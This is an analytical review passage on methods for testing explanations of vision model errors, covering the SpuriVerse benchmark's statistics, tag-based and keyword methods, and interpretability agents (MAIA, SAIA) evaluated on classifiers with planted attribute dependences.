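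Goyal's group, by contrast, would change age and hold the hair fixed. The two approaches can give very different estimates of age's effect. Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of young faces with dark hair, 12% of old faces with dark hair and 30% of old faces with grey hair. If the hair stays dark, ageing raises the error rate by 2 percentage points. If ageing turns the hair grey in 60% of the faces, the error rate becomes 0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 30% = 22.8%, a rise of 12.8 points.

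Both numbers are correct. The larger one measures how much worse the classifier would perform on people as they age, which is what matters for fairness. The smaller one shows that age itself causes few of the errors, so engineers should work on how the classifier handles grey hair. Changing only the hair would measure its effect directly.

Letting the generator determine which other features change with an edit would be worse than either policy. StyleGAN2 gives long-haired men beards, perhaps because the two often occur together in its training photographs, but long hair doesn't cause beards. Dash and colleagues avoid this by specifying a graph of which features affect which others, though they concede that their method depends on the graph being correct. They chose not to edit gender because people disagree about what it affects, and they object to an earlier graph in which gender affects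 smiling and narrow eyes. They assume that hair colour, pale skin and bangs don't affect one another.

The choice also changes what the 2020 result on skin tone means. The regression by Balakrishnan and colleagues holds hair length fixed. If dark-skinned women in some population wear their hair short more often, because of its texture or custom, the regression leaves out one way the classifier fails them. A near-zero coefficient for skin tone can give engineers a reason to examine hair length, but the errors on dark-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits are still real.

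## Umbrellas and rain: testing explanations of vision-language model errors

Researchers can test a face classifier on a short list of attributes because it answers only one question. A vision-language model takes any question about any picture, so nobody can list the likely causes of its errors in advance. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) therefore collected questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly, asked GPT-4o to suggest what had misled it, and tested the suggestions on generated images.

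The paper's example is a photograph of someone holding an umbrella in sunshine. When asked about the weather, the model answers "rainy". The umbrella is the suspected cause, so the test compares sunny scenes with and without one.

### How many explanations survived

| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks | 55,911 | – |
| GPT-4o answered wrongly | 11,225 | 20% |
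| GPT-4o blamed a misleading feature | 1,717 | 15% |
| Human reviewers agreed | 194 | 11% |
| Accuracy differed enough on generated images | 124 | 64% |

Two members of the research team reviewed GPT-4o's explanations and rejected 89% of them. The test with generated images then ruled out 36% of the rest. The 64% survival rate therefore applies only to explanations that the reviewers had already found convincing.

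The group didn't run the test on the 1,523 explanations the reviewers rejected. If many of them would have passed, either the reviewers rejected real causes or the test is too easy to pass. Testing a random 100 of these explanations would cost $160 at the 8 cents per image the group paid.

GPT-4o had no record of how it had reached its earlier answers. The published prompt includes the picture, the question, the wrong answer and the right one. It then states that the error is most likely due to a spurious correlation (a misleading association between a feature and an answer) and requests the two features most likely to be responsible. Anyone who knew that the wrong answer was "rainy" would point to the umbrella. The group reports that this step rejected 85% of the errors, but it is unclear how it could, since the prompt already states the conclusion. If GPT-4o names two features, such as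 an umbrella and a raincoat, and the reviewers keep both, the test can't show which one matters.

### Sunny scenes with and without an umbrella

GPT-4o next writes two one-sentence descriptions. The first describes a scene where "sunny" is the right answer, such as a woman walking through a park in bright sunshine. The second describes the same scene with an umbrella added. Stable Diffusion generates ten images from each description. This is a prompt-based test, like the one for flies on flowers, so every image shows a different woman and park.

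When the prompt includes an umbrella, the image generator may also add a dark sky or a wet path, just as it may add a hoverfly when the prompt includes a flower. "Rainy" would then be a reasonable answer. The group checked the images by hand and rewrote descriptions that produced images that didn't match them. That should catch falling rain, but a slightly greyer sky is easier to miss.

The second description also always contains an extra object, so a woman holding a kite would be a better comparison than a woman holding nothing. This matters for much of the collection, because 37% of the 124 survivors fall into "visual predominance", the largest of the group's six categories, in which the model answers according to the most prominent object in the scene. For those errors, any large object might have the same effect, and the name given to the feature would then be too narrow.

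Another weakness of the annotation tool was that it let reviewers see how models answered one image from each set while they could still rewrite the descriptions. Reviewers were supposed to rewrite only when images were unfaithful, but one who has just seen a model answer "sunny" may look harder for a flaw in the picture. Hiding the answers until the descriptions were final would have prevented this.

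### Passing by chance

An explanation passed the test if accuracy was at least 30 percentage points lower with the feature than without it in at least one of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max). Each set had ten images, so a 30-point difference meant three more errors.

Suppose the umbrella has no effect and a model answers each image correctly with probability one half. Let $X$ be the number of correct answers without the umbrella and $Y$ the number with it. Then $X + (10 - Y)$ behaves like the number of heads in 20 coin tosses, and the explanation passes if that number is at least 13:

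$$\Pr(X - Y \ge 3) = \frac{1}{2^{20}}\sum_{k=13}^{20}\binom{20}{k} = \frac{137{,}980}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.13.$$

Three independent models give three chances to pass, so the probability that at least one does is $1 - (1 - 0.13)^3$, or about 35%.

An accuracy of 50% is the worst case, because the results then vary most. If the models were right 80% of the time, the two probabilities would be about 8% and 22%. More images would help a great deal, as these figures for 50% accuracy and the same 30-point rule show:

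| Images in each set | One model passes by chance | At least one of three independent models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 35% |
| 20 | 4% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The three models' results are not independent, because all three models see the same 20 images. If the ten umbrella pictures happen to include several with hazy light, all three models will probably do worse on them. False passes therefore tend to occur together, and the chance that at least one model passes is between 13% and 35%.

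These rates put a rough limit on how many of the 124 survivors passed by luck. If $R$ of the 194 explanations are real, all the real ones passed, and false ones pass 35% of the time, then $R + 0.35(194 - R) = 124$, which gives about 87 real causes and 37 lucky passes. If some real causes failed, then more of the 194 are real and fewer passes were lucky, so we should expect at most about 37 false survivors at this rate. If the three models always passed or failed together, the limit would be about 11. Luck alone can't explain all 124 passes, since 194 false explanations would produce about 67 at most.

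The researchers could use answers they already have to estimate how many explanations passed by chance. They would count the explanations for which some model did at least 30 points *better* with the suspected feature. Chance produces differences in both directions equally often, so this count should be close to the number that passed by chance, unless some of the features do help.

Repeating the test on new images would be better still. A useless explanation that had passed because of one model would pass again with that model only 13% of the time, which would bring the 35% down to about 4.5%. Repeating the test for all 124 explanations that passed would cost about $200. The new results would also give a fairer estimate of each effect, because selecting explanations for a large difference tends to exaggerate that difference.

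Neither remedy helps if every image with an umbrella also has a grey sky. To address that, the group would need to vary the wording of the prompt or edit an umbrella into a picture without changing the sky.

### The 70 that failed

The group doesn't report how many explanations were dropped because Stable Diffusion couldn't draw them. But the cost estimate in the June 2025 preprint covers images for all 194 explanations, and the only filter described after that is the 30-point rule. So all 70 dropped explanations probably failed that test, although the paper doesn't confirm this.

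An explanation can fail the test and still be correct. Suppose an umbrella really lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%. With ten images in each set, the test would show a difference of 30 points or more only about 40% of the time. If three independent models had this weakness, the test would miss it in all three about one time in five. A correct explanation can also fail because the generated scenes are too easy. If every image shows bright sun, a model may answer "sunny" all 20 times, even though an umbrella misleads it when the weather is harder to judge.

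An explanation can pass the test if the feature harms only Gemini, even though all the original errors were GPT-4o's. The published results don't separate the passes by model, so 124 is not the number of GPT-4o errors that the test explained. Even a clear effect on GPT-4o would be an average over new pictures, and a patch of cloud might have mattered more than the umbrella in the original photograph.

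### Fifteen models

The finished benchmark has 124 original photographs and 1,240 generated images, ten for each surviving feature. All the generated images contain the misleading feature. The group tested 15 models on both sets and on 1,240 questions drawn at random from the source benchmarks. These are the accuracies in the final version of the paper:

| Model | Original photographs | Generated, with the feature | Random questions |
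|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 24.0% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.8% | 40.2% | 78.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 27.1% | 43.3% | 78.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 28.1% | 35.9% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 33.1% | 45.0% | 80.7% |
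| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 31.5% | 36.7% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 25.3% | 29.9% | 73.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 71.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Guessing scores as high as 40.7% because many of the questions have only two options. Every model did worse than that on the original photographs, which the group had chosen because GPT-4o got them wrong. GPT-4o would have scored zero if it always gave the same answer to the same question. It scored 17.3%, so about one in six of its errors disappeared when it answered again, and some of the mistakes the group set out to explain were partly random. Other models share many of GPT-4o's weaknesses, which lowers their scores too.

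Selection also helps to explain why most models did better on the generated images. The June 2025 preprint reported that o3 scored 50.0% on these and 29.0% on the originals, a gap similar to the one in the final version. The researchers attributed the improvement to simpler pictures. This is surely part of the explanation, since a one-sentence prompt produces a clean scene without the small objects and clutter of a real photograph. But if simplicity explained everything, the gap should not vary so much between models. It was 30 points for GPT-4o, the largest, compared with 18 for o3 and about zero for the two LLaVA models. The way the originals were selected made GPT-4o's score on them low, so its score could rise on new pictures. GPT-4o-mini gained only 5 points, so being related to GPT-4o doesn't predict the gap well. Measuring how much easier the generated scenes are would require new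 photographs of umbrellas in sunshine, collected without first checking GPT-4o's answers on them.

The generated images are also a selected set, because the group used the same ten images to decide whether a feature passed and then to score the models. This biases downwards the scores of the three models used for selection, and probably those of similar models. Scoring the models on new images would remove the bias.

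The random questions can't show the umbrella's effect. GPT-4o had answered 80% of all the benchmark questions correctly, so a random sample was bound to give a score near 80%, and it gave 82%. The sample has the same mix of benchmarks as the originals but different questions and pictures. The gap would look similar if the researchers had simply collected hard questions, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that the misleading feature makes the questions hard. The right comparison is with the ten sunny pictures without an umbrella for the same question. The researchers made such pictures for every explanation, but the results table leaves out the accuracy on them, so nobody can use it to calculate the attribute effect for any of the 15 models.

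Differences of a few points between models mean little here, because scores changed by much more than that between the preprint and the final version. On the originals, Llama 3.2 11B fell from 37.9% to 25.3%, and LLaVA-1.6 rose from 15.3% to 29.7%. The final version reports spreads of 0.8 and 3.0 points, so something other than random variation must have changed.

### Telling the model to ignore the umbrella

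The group also tried a prompt that warns the model about misleading features, asks it to describe them, and tells it to answer without using them. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 16.1% to 41.9% on the originals and from 42.9% to 58.1% on the generated images, but fell by 2 points on random questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without the warning raised accuracy by 9 points on the originals and 5 points on the generated images.

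The improvement on the original images is weaker evidence that GPT-4o can detect the sunshine but gives it too little weight. When five answers in six are wrong, almost anything that changes a model's answers will raise its score, especially if there are only two options. The 15-point rise on the generated images is better evidence, because GPT-4o was already right on nearly half of them.

Training had a much larger effect. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images for some of the features raised its accuracy on original photographs with other features from 35.2% to 78.4%. Llama 3.2 11B's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 80.0%. On random questions, the two models' accuracy fell by 14 and 17 points. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to ignore misleading features in general, and that shortcuts had been helping them on ordinary questions.

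### When the answer is usually B

A later study of the same benchmark suggests a more mundane explanation for part of that improvement. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that option B is the correct answer to more than 60% of the SpuriVerse questions. A model that ignored the picture and always answered B would score higher than all 15 models in the table. The skew may come from GPT-4o. If it tends to choose the first option when unsure, its errors will be concentrated in questions whose answer is B.

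This doesn't undermine the comparison that selected the 124 features. Each question has the same options with and without the umbrella, so a preference for one letter affects both sets alike. It does affect any score on the umbrella pictures alone. It affects fine-tuning most, because a model can learn the letter from the training questions.

Ye and colleagues shuffled the options and tested again. Plain Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped from 43.4% to 37.5%, while Llama 3.2 11B stayed just under 40%. A version of Llama that they had fine-tuned on 641 questions from other benchmarks scored 10 points higher than the plain model before shuffling, but was level with it afterward. The fine-tuned models in the original study may also have gained from the order of the options. Always answering B wouldn't take a model to 78%, but the rest of the rise need not come from looking at the sky. In every training example,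 the answer that the scene seems to suggest is wrong, so a model could learn to pick the less obvious option. That habit would also explain the drop in accuracy on ordinary questions.

Photographs of umbrellas in real rain would distinguish the two explanations. A model that had learned to use the sky would answer "rainy" for these photographs and "sunny" for the park, while a model that had learned to discount umbrellas would misclassify the rainy photographs.

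To reduce these errors, Ye and colleagues split the work between two models. A language model that can't see the picture asks a vision model simple questions, such as whether any raindrops are visible, and works out the answer from the replies. The vision model must refuse questions that call for interpretation. With training, this raised accuracy on the shuffled questions from 37.5% to 53.8% when Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the vision model, although asking that model to reason step by step was enough to reach 47.4%. On a set of ordinary questions, the trained system gained only 1 point over the plain model, so the improvement is mostly specific to the misleading pictures. Letting the vision model answer every question lowered accuracy on the shuffled questions from 53.8% to 51.4%.

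They also had people read the written reasoning for 30 questions. These readers judged that 23 of the split system's answers didn't rely on the misleading feature, compared with 13 of the plain model's. The readers knew which feature was suspected of misleading the models. They could also judge only the written reasoning, and an umbrella can affect a model's answer even when it doesn't appear in that reasoning.

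All the models in these two studies date from early 2025 or earlier, including Gemma 3, on which Ye and colleagues measured 33.6%. These models' scores don't show how often 2026 models mistake an umbrella for rain.

### Tags instead of explanations

In SpuriVerse, a model proposes a cause after seeing a single error. An explanation drawn from many errors at once should be less of a guess. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, used a tagging model to label every picture in a dataset with words such as "black", "branch" or "snow", and then searched for combinations of tags on which a classifier did badly. For a class $c$ with accuracy $A_c$, they accept a set of tags $S$ if the accuracy $A_S$ on pictures that have all of them satisfies

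$$A_S \le A_c - 0.30 \quad\text{and}\quad A_{S \setminus t} \ge A_S + b_{|S|} \ \text{ for every tag } t \text{ in } S.$$

The second condition removes unnecessary tags by requiring that dropping any one tag make the pictures easier by at least $b$, which is 10 points for pairs of tags, 5 for sets of three and 2.5 for sets of four. At least 30 pictures must have all the tags.

On Living17, a set of 88,400 photographs in 17 animal classes, the search found 132 such combinations for a ResNet-50. One was a black ape hanging from a branch. On photographs that the search hadn't used, the classifier recognised 69% to 73% of the apes with any one of the three tags, 55% to 56% with any two, and 41% with all three.

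For about 86% of the 132 combinations, accuracy was at least 25 points lower on unused photographs. This repeat test, which SpuriVerse lacks, makes chance an unlikely explanation for most of them. It confirms the error slices but doesn't show what causes the errors. The cause could be a black species that often hangs from branches, such as the siamang, just as hoverflies could explain the errors on flowers.

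Rezaei and colleagues then generated images. For each class except butterflies and dogs, which the classifier almost never got wrong, they picked two tag combinations that were hard for the classifier and two on which it was always right. ChatGPT turned the tags into captions, and a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on Living17 generated 50 images for each caption. The classifier generally did worse on the images from the hard captions, which they take as further support for their descriptions.

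With 50 images per caption, a large gap is very unlikely to be chance, but the captions differ in too many ways. Those for apes describe a black ape on a tree branch, an ape in the sky, a gorilla sitting near a tree trunk, and a mother ape. No two of them differ by only one tag, so the results can't show whether colour, posture, species or background is responsible. SpuriVerse's two descriptions differ by little more than the umbrella, but it has too few images to measure the umbrella's effect.

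Testing the three ape tags would require eight captions, one for each combination of present and absent tags, such as "a black ape hanging from a branch", "a brown ape hanging from a branch" and "a black ape sitting on a branch". At 50 images per caption, the test would need 400 images. The captions would also have to name the species to account for the siamang.

Turning tags into a caption introduces new errors. The tagging model assigns the tag "white" without identifying what is white. One hard combination for foxes was "zoo" and "white", with 35% accuracy compared with 82% for all foxes. The white object was sometimes the fox and sometimes something else, but a caption writer will probably describe a white fox in a zoo. Rezaei and colleagues recognise this risk, so they leave language models out of the main method. On 100 butterfly photographs, 87% of the tagging model's tags were correct,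 and it found 82% of the tags that applied.

### Single keywords and tests on real photographs

Some methods reduce the explanation to one word. Bias-to-Text (Kim et al., 2023) extracts keywords from captions to find concepts associated with lower accuracy. Generated images could also be used to test a keyword, but the tester has to decide what it should look like. "Umbrella" could mean an open umbrella over someone's head, a folded one on a chair, or a beach parasol, which is a sign of sunshine. A tester who used parasols might find no effect and wrongly rule out "umbrella" as a cause of the errors. Testing one word at a time can also miss attributes that matter only in combination, as with the orange minivans in the snow.

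Another option is to check a worded explanation on real photographs without generating anything. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, do this for models that locate objects in a scene. A language model proposes possible causes, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A vision-language model then answers yes or no to whether each object fits the description, and the program turns its raw scores for the two answers into a number from 0 to 1:

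$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}.$$

If the explanation is right, errors should become more frequent as $c$ rises. The program sorts the objects by $c$, fits a straight line to the errors within a sliding window, and keeps the explanation if the slope in any window is above 0.2.

That rule is even easier to pass by chance than the 30-point one. The program accepts windows with as few as five objects. If five objects have scores running from 0.90 to 0.94 in equal steps and the model gets only the highest-scoring one wrong, the slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold. The group also offers a stricter version that requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between score and error and a p-value below 0.05.

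Their benchmark doesn't fully expose this weakness. Three experts defined its error slices, and the group replaced the models' predictions outside those slices with correct answers, which removes most of the stray errors that could produce a false slope. On this benchmark, 73% of the top ten objects the method returned for a slice belonged to that slice, compared with 63% for the best alternative.

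Real photographs avoid the image generator's biases, but things that occur together in the world also tend to occur together in photographs. Most open umbrellas are out in the rain, so an ordinary collection has too few photographs of umbrellas in sunshine, which would help separate the effect of the umbrella from that of the rain.

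## Classifiers with a planted dependence: checking the test against a known answer

SpuriVerse's generated test passed 124 of 194 explanations, but there is no way to tell which of them are right because nobody knows what misled GPT-4o. The most direct way to measure how often a generated test is wrong is to run it on models that a researcher has deliberately made dependent on a known attribute.

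Some of the groups in earlier sections did this on a small scale. Goyal's group knew the true effect of colour on the network that classified bars, and Luo's group trained a classifier to associate youth with bangs. With many planted dependences, researchers can count how often a method finds the right one. If they add models with nothing planted, they can also count how often the method reports a dependence that doesn't exist.

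### MAIA and its artificial neurons

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent that runs such experiments. In MAIA, the vision-language model GPT-4V writes and runs short Python programs. These can fetch the 15 real photographs that produce the strongest response, generate pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, edit pictures with InstructPix2Pix, and measure the response to each. GPT-4V reads the results and writes the next program, until it outputs a description.

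Most of the group's tests concern single neurons, the units inside a network that respond to particular features. Nobody knows the true description of a real neuron, so the group built 85 artificial ones from software that finds and outlines whatever a phrase names. Some responded to one thing (stripes), some to either of two things (trains or instruments), and some to one thing only when another was present (a dog with a leash).

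Human judges then compared pairs of descriptions with the true one. They preferred MAIA's descriptions 73% of the time to those of MILAN, an older program that only captions the pictures a neuron responds to most strongly, and 53% of the time to those of human experts using the same tools. The experts described only a quarter of the neurons, about 21, so the 53% result is effectively a tie.

Rott Shaham and colleagues say that MAIA still needs a person to catch confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from small samples. One of its tools, InstructPix2Pix, sometimes failed to remove an object, so the group told MAIA to request a replacement instead ("replace the bowtie with a plain shirt"). MAIA's descriptions improved when DALL-E 3 replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5, which suggests that poor images had limited the agent.

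### A bird detector that needs a beach

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to whole recognition models in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. They built 130 models with 18 kinds of planted dependence.

| Group | Examples | Models listed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour or material | a red bus, a wooden chair | 31 |
| Setting or state | a bird on a beach, an open umbrella | 40 |
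| Age or gender of a person | an apron on a woman, glasses on an older person | 30 |
| The same, reversed | an apron on a man, glasses on a younger person | 30 |

(The published lists add up to 131.)

Each model combines two existing programs. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from their names, gives a score $O(x)$ for the object in image $x$. A second program decides whether the attribute is present. For most attributes this is SigLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a phrase. For age and gender it is a face classifier. For a bird detector that depends on beaches, the final score is

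$$C(x) = \begin{cases} O(x) & \text{if there is a bird on a beach,}\\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if there is a bird but no beach,}\\ \text{a random number from 0 to 0.1} & \text{if there is no bird.}\end{cases}$$

The factor $1-\alpha$ comes from a poster by Li and colleagues. Their paper says instead that the score is multiplied by $\alpha$, but also that a higher $\alpha$ means a stronger dependence, and these statements contradict each other. Suppose Grounding DINO gives 0.80 to a bird on a beach and 0.80 to a bird in a forest:

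| $\alpha$ | Beach | Forest, multiplying by $1-\alpha$ | Forest, multiplying by $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The group tested $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.9$ and called 0.9 the harsher setting, which only makes sense with $1-\alpha$. Their appendix also reports that accuracy drops sharply as $\alpha$ rises, though one line there describes $\alpha = 1.0$ as "no discount", presumably a slip for 0. At 0.9, a bird in a forest scores about as low as a picture with no bird, so the dependence should be easy to see.

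The appendix reports a rare measurement of how much a known reliance increases errors. Values of $\alpha$ up to 0.3 lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points, but when $\alpha$ was about 0.7, accuracy for colour dependences fell below 20%. With a cut-off of 0.5, for instance, the forest bird would still count as a bird at $\alpha = 0.3$, where its score is 0.56, but not at $\alpha = 0.5$, where its score is 0.40.

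### From "educational settings" to a child

The group's agent, SAIA, starts much as MAIA does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, proposes attributes, generates and edits images to test them, reads the scores and draws a conclusion. MAIA would stop there, but SAIA sends its conclusion to a separate language model, which writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten for pictures that should score low. All twenty pictures must contain the object. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, the agent gets the pictures and scores back, along with the ten real photographs that score highest, and starts another round. The limit is ten rounds, which cost about $3, but most runs stopped after two to four.

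For one teddy bear detector, SAIA first concluded that the model relied on "educational settings". In the sample on the poster, the classroom pictures, which should have scored high, got 0.72, 0.78 and 0.41. The pictures without a classroom, which should have scored low, got 0.47, 0.47 and 0.44, so one classroom picture scored below all of them. SAIA reviewed the scores and reported that the highest came from pictures of a child interacting directly with the bear, while classrooms without people scored only moderately, which gave it a better hypothesis for the next round.

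The benchmark includes a teddy bear detector that depends on a young person being present, which fits this example. If this is that detector, "interacting" is too specific, because the detector would work as well with a child asleep beside the bear as with one hugging it. Another round could compare the two cases.

SAIA also revised its first explanation for a suit detector. It initially attributed high scores to corporate settings, but found that some suits in offices scored low and some elsewhere scored high, and finally concluded that the score depended on the wearer's gender. In the poster's final sample, men in suits scored 0.65 to 0.75, and the pictures predicted to score low scored 0.17 to 0.27. Image generators probably draw mostly men when the prompt describes a suit in an office, so the office was a proxy for a male wearer, as green was a proxy for the outdoors in the pictures of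 Persian cats.

### What a predictiveness score measures

The group's main measure is the predictiveness score. They generate ten pictures that should score high according to the explanation and ten that should score low, apply a cut-off to the model's actual scores, and count matches:

$$P = \frac{\text{number of pictures on the predicted side of the cut-off}}{20}.$$

An explanation that has nothing to do with the model's behaviour should get about 0.5.

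Li and colleagues plot the average for each round but do not give the numerical values. The average rises over the rounds at both settings of $\alpha$ and approaches the score of the correct description, which serves as the upper limit. It levels off sooner at $\alpha = 0.9$ than at $\alpha = 0.5$, where it starts lower and fluctuates in the early rounds.

SAIA outperformed all three competing methods. One captions the highest-scoring photographs, as MILAN does. Another is a MAIA-style agent that has SAIA's tools and language model but doesn't recheck its conclusion. The third runs ten such agents independently and keeps the explanation with the highest predictiveness score. The comparison with this third method is the most informative, because it shows that SAIA's gain doesn't come just from having ten attempts. The third method should, if anything, have had an advantage, since it selected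 its explanation by the same measure used to compare the methods.

A wrong explanation can still score well, as "corporate settings" could for the suit detector. If the generator draws a man in nine of the ten office pictures and in three of the ten others, the explanation matches the model's answers on 9 + 7 = 16 of the 20 pictures and scores 0.80 without naming the cause. New pictures from the same generator will not expose the mistake, because they contain the same association between offices and men. The paper lists Flux.1-dev as the generator for SAIA's self-evaluation and DALL-E 3 for the final evaluation, but both learned from captioned pictures and may well share the association. A prompt that breaks the association, such as a woman in a suit in an office, exposes the mistake.

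With so few pictures, a single score is also uncertain. For 16 matches out of 20, a 95% interval runs from 56% to 94%. Averaged over 130 models, the uncertainty shrinks to about 1.5 points either way, so it hardly affects the benchmark averages, but it matters to someone who runs SAIA once on one model. Each extra round also gives a wrong explanation another chance to pass, as happened with the three models in SpuriVerse. A larger batch of pictures, used only once after the agent has stopped, would give a fairer score. The generators run on a single desktop graphics card, so the extra pictures would mainly take more time.

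Since the right answers were known, the group also checked the explanations directly by asking GPT-4 which of two descriptions was closer to the truth. At $\alpha = 0.9$, it chose SAIA's over those of the three competing methods 59% to 62% of the time. The preference was weaker at $\alpha = 0.5$. The advantage is real but modest, since choosing at random for four models in five and always choosing SAIA's description for the fifth would give a rate of 60%. Surprisingly, the paper doesn't report how many of the 130 planted attributes the agent named correctly, which is the simplest figure that a benchmark with known answers allows.

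### Ties on women and aprons on men

SAIA did worse on the 30 models with reversed demographic dependences, such as a tie detector that responds more strongly when a woman wears the tie. Its scores still improved with each round. Li and colleagues think the language model's expectations limit which attributes it proposes. That is likely, but the image generator may also contribute. They found that the generator almost always produced a man when given the prompt "a person wearing a tie". An agent that never mentions gender in its prompts would then get almost only low scores from this detector, with few high scores to compare them with.

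The two causes need different fixes. A checklist of attributes would help if the agent doesn't think of gender, but if the generator can't draw the unusual picture, even the correct description will score badly. Comparing SAIA's score with the correct description's score on just these 30 models would show which problem is larger.

### When two attributes matter

The group built ten more models with two planted dependences each. Five need both attributes and five need only one of the two. For a bench detector that depends on wood and beaches, the scores look like this:

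| Bench | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden, on a beach | high | high |
| Wooden, in a city | low | high |
| Metal, on a beach | low | high |
| Metal, in a city | low | low |

The numbers of models on which each agent found neither, one or both of the attributes were:

| Models | Agent | Neither | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | MAIA-style | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Both needed | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
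| Either is enough | MAIA-style | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Either is enough | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |

SAIA found both attributes in 80% of the models that needed both, while the MAIA-style agent found both in none. With five models each, that difference is barely large enough to be unlikely by chance (two-sided exact p about 0.05). SAIA's drop from 80% to 20% could be chance (p about 0.21), but there are good reasons to expect a drop.

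When the model needs both attributes, a half-right explanation is easy to detect. If SAIA concludes "wooden benches", most of the wooden benches in the next batch will not be on a beach, so they will score low and the agent will have to look again. When either attribute is enough, every wooden bench scores high, as predicted. Only a metal bench on a beach would contradict the explanation, and one such picture among the twenty still leaves a score of 0.95.

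Edits can miss a dependence in a similar way. If the agent starts from an image of a wooden bench on a beach and changes the wood to metal, the score stays high because of the beach. If it then restores the wood and moves the bench to a city, the wood keeps the score high. Testing one attribute at a time would suggest that neither matters, as it did with the orange minivans in the snow.

Li and colleagues blame the low figure on the agent stopping once it has found one attribute. That explains only one of the four failures, because in the other three the agent found neither attribute. A better explanation for those three, given in their appendix, is that the agent picked up features that often occur with the planted ones. For the bench it reported "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", perhaps because such benches are often wooden.

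SAIA checks each explanation only on pictures derived from that explanation. In evaluating MAIA on real neurons, Rott Shaham and colleagues partly avoided this problem by pooling the test prompts written from every method's description. A description that mentioned only trains could therefore fail on a picture of a dog suggested by another description.

### When the image generator fails

To test what happens when the generator fails, Li and colleagues replaced the agent's prompt with an empty one in half of the calls to the generator, which produced unrelated pictures. In 80% of these corrupted trials, the agent detected the problem and either changed its approach or ignored the pictures. It often switched from generating a picture to editing a real photograph.

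A second experiment used a generator with a known bias. The model under test was a tie detector that depended on men. Whenever the agent wrote "a person", the program replaced it with "a man" in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of cases and with "a woman" in the rest. The agent found the right dependence at all five settings, but it took more rounds when the generator was biased towards men.

Both faults are easier to deal with than those in the earlier sections. An unrelated picture is obvious to anyone who looks at it. The gender experiment changed only the phrase "a person", so the agent could still write "a man" or "a woman" and get a picture of that gender. With the chest X-rays, however, rewording the prompt was not enough to get a clean edit. A harder trial would make the generator add the second attribute to only some of the pictures, even when the prompt rules it out.

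### A coded switch and a learned shortcut

A planted dependence of this kind is a rule added to a working detector, such as lowering its score by a fixed fraction when SigLIP finds no beach. A classifier that learns a shortcut from its training photographs may instead respond to sand colour, a straight horizon and bright light in different amounts, and there may be no short phrase for that mixture. The attributes SigLIP checks for all began as phrases, so an agent like SAIA, which has to answer in words, can name them more easily. The benchmark therefore probably overstates how well SAIA would do on learned shortcuts.

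The known answer is also only as reliable as the attribute detector. If SigLIP classifies a desert as a beach, the model actually depends on sand, and an agent that reports sand is right even though its answer doesn't match the official description. More generally, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists subjective or incomplete reference explanations among the things that can mislead an evaluation.

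Every model in the benchmark has a planted dependence, and SAIA is told that its task is to find one, so the benchmark can't measure how often SAIA would report a dependence where none exists. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 would be an easy way to remove the planted dependence. Grounding DINO has weaknesses of its own, so some of the dependences SAIA reported on such a model might be real, but the rate at which it reported them would give a useful upper limit on its false alarm rate.

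Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA once on a shortcut that a network had learned on its own. They used the Spawrious dataset, which contains generated pictures of four dog breeds. Each breed appears mostly against one kind of background in the training set and against others in the test set. They trained a ResNet-18, an older classifier, on these pictures, then had MAIA run experiments on 50 units in the classifier's last layer and keep those that responded to the breed regardless of background.

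| Units used for the final answer | Accuracy with changed backgrounds |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 73.1% |
| The 50 most informative | 77.9% |
| 22 of those, by a statistical rule | 75.7% |
| 22 of those, chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |
| 22 chosen with balanced data | 86.5% |

Removing the units MAIA rejected reduced the errors, which is good evidence that it learned something about the shortcut from its experiments. The result doesn't show that MAIA described each unit correctly, and four breeds with a handful of backgrounds are a much smaller problem than an unknown dependence in ImageNet. But training a network on a deliberately skewed dataset imitates a natural fault better than a coded switch does, and many of the 130 dependences could be planted this way.

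### Scientists, pedestrians and errors

SAIA also examined two models with no planted dependence. It tested CLIP with phrases such as "A picture of a scientist" and reported that the model relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It reported that YOLOv8, a detector trained for driving scenes, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and favours rear and 45-degree views of bikers.

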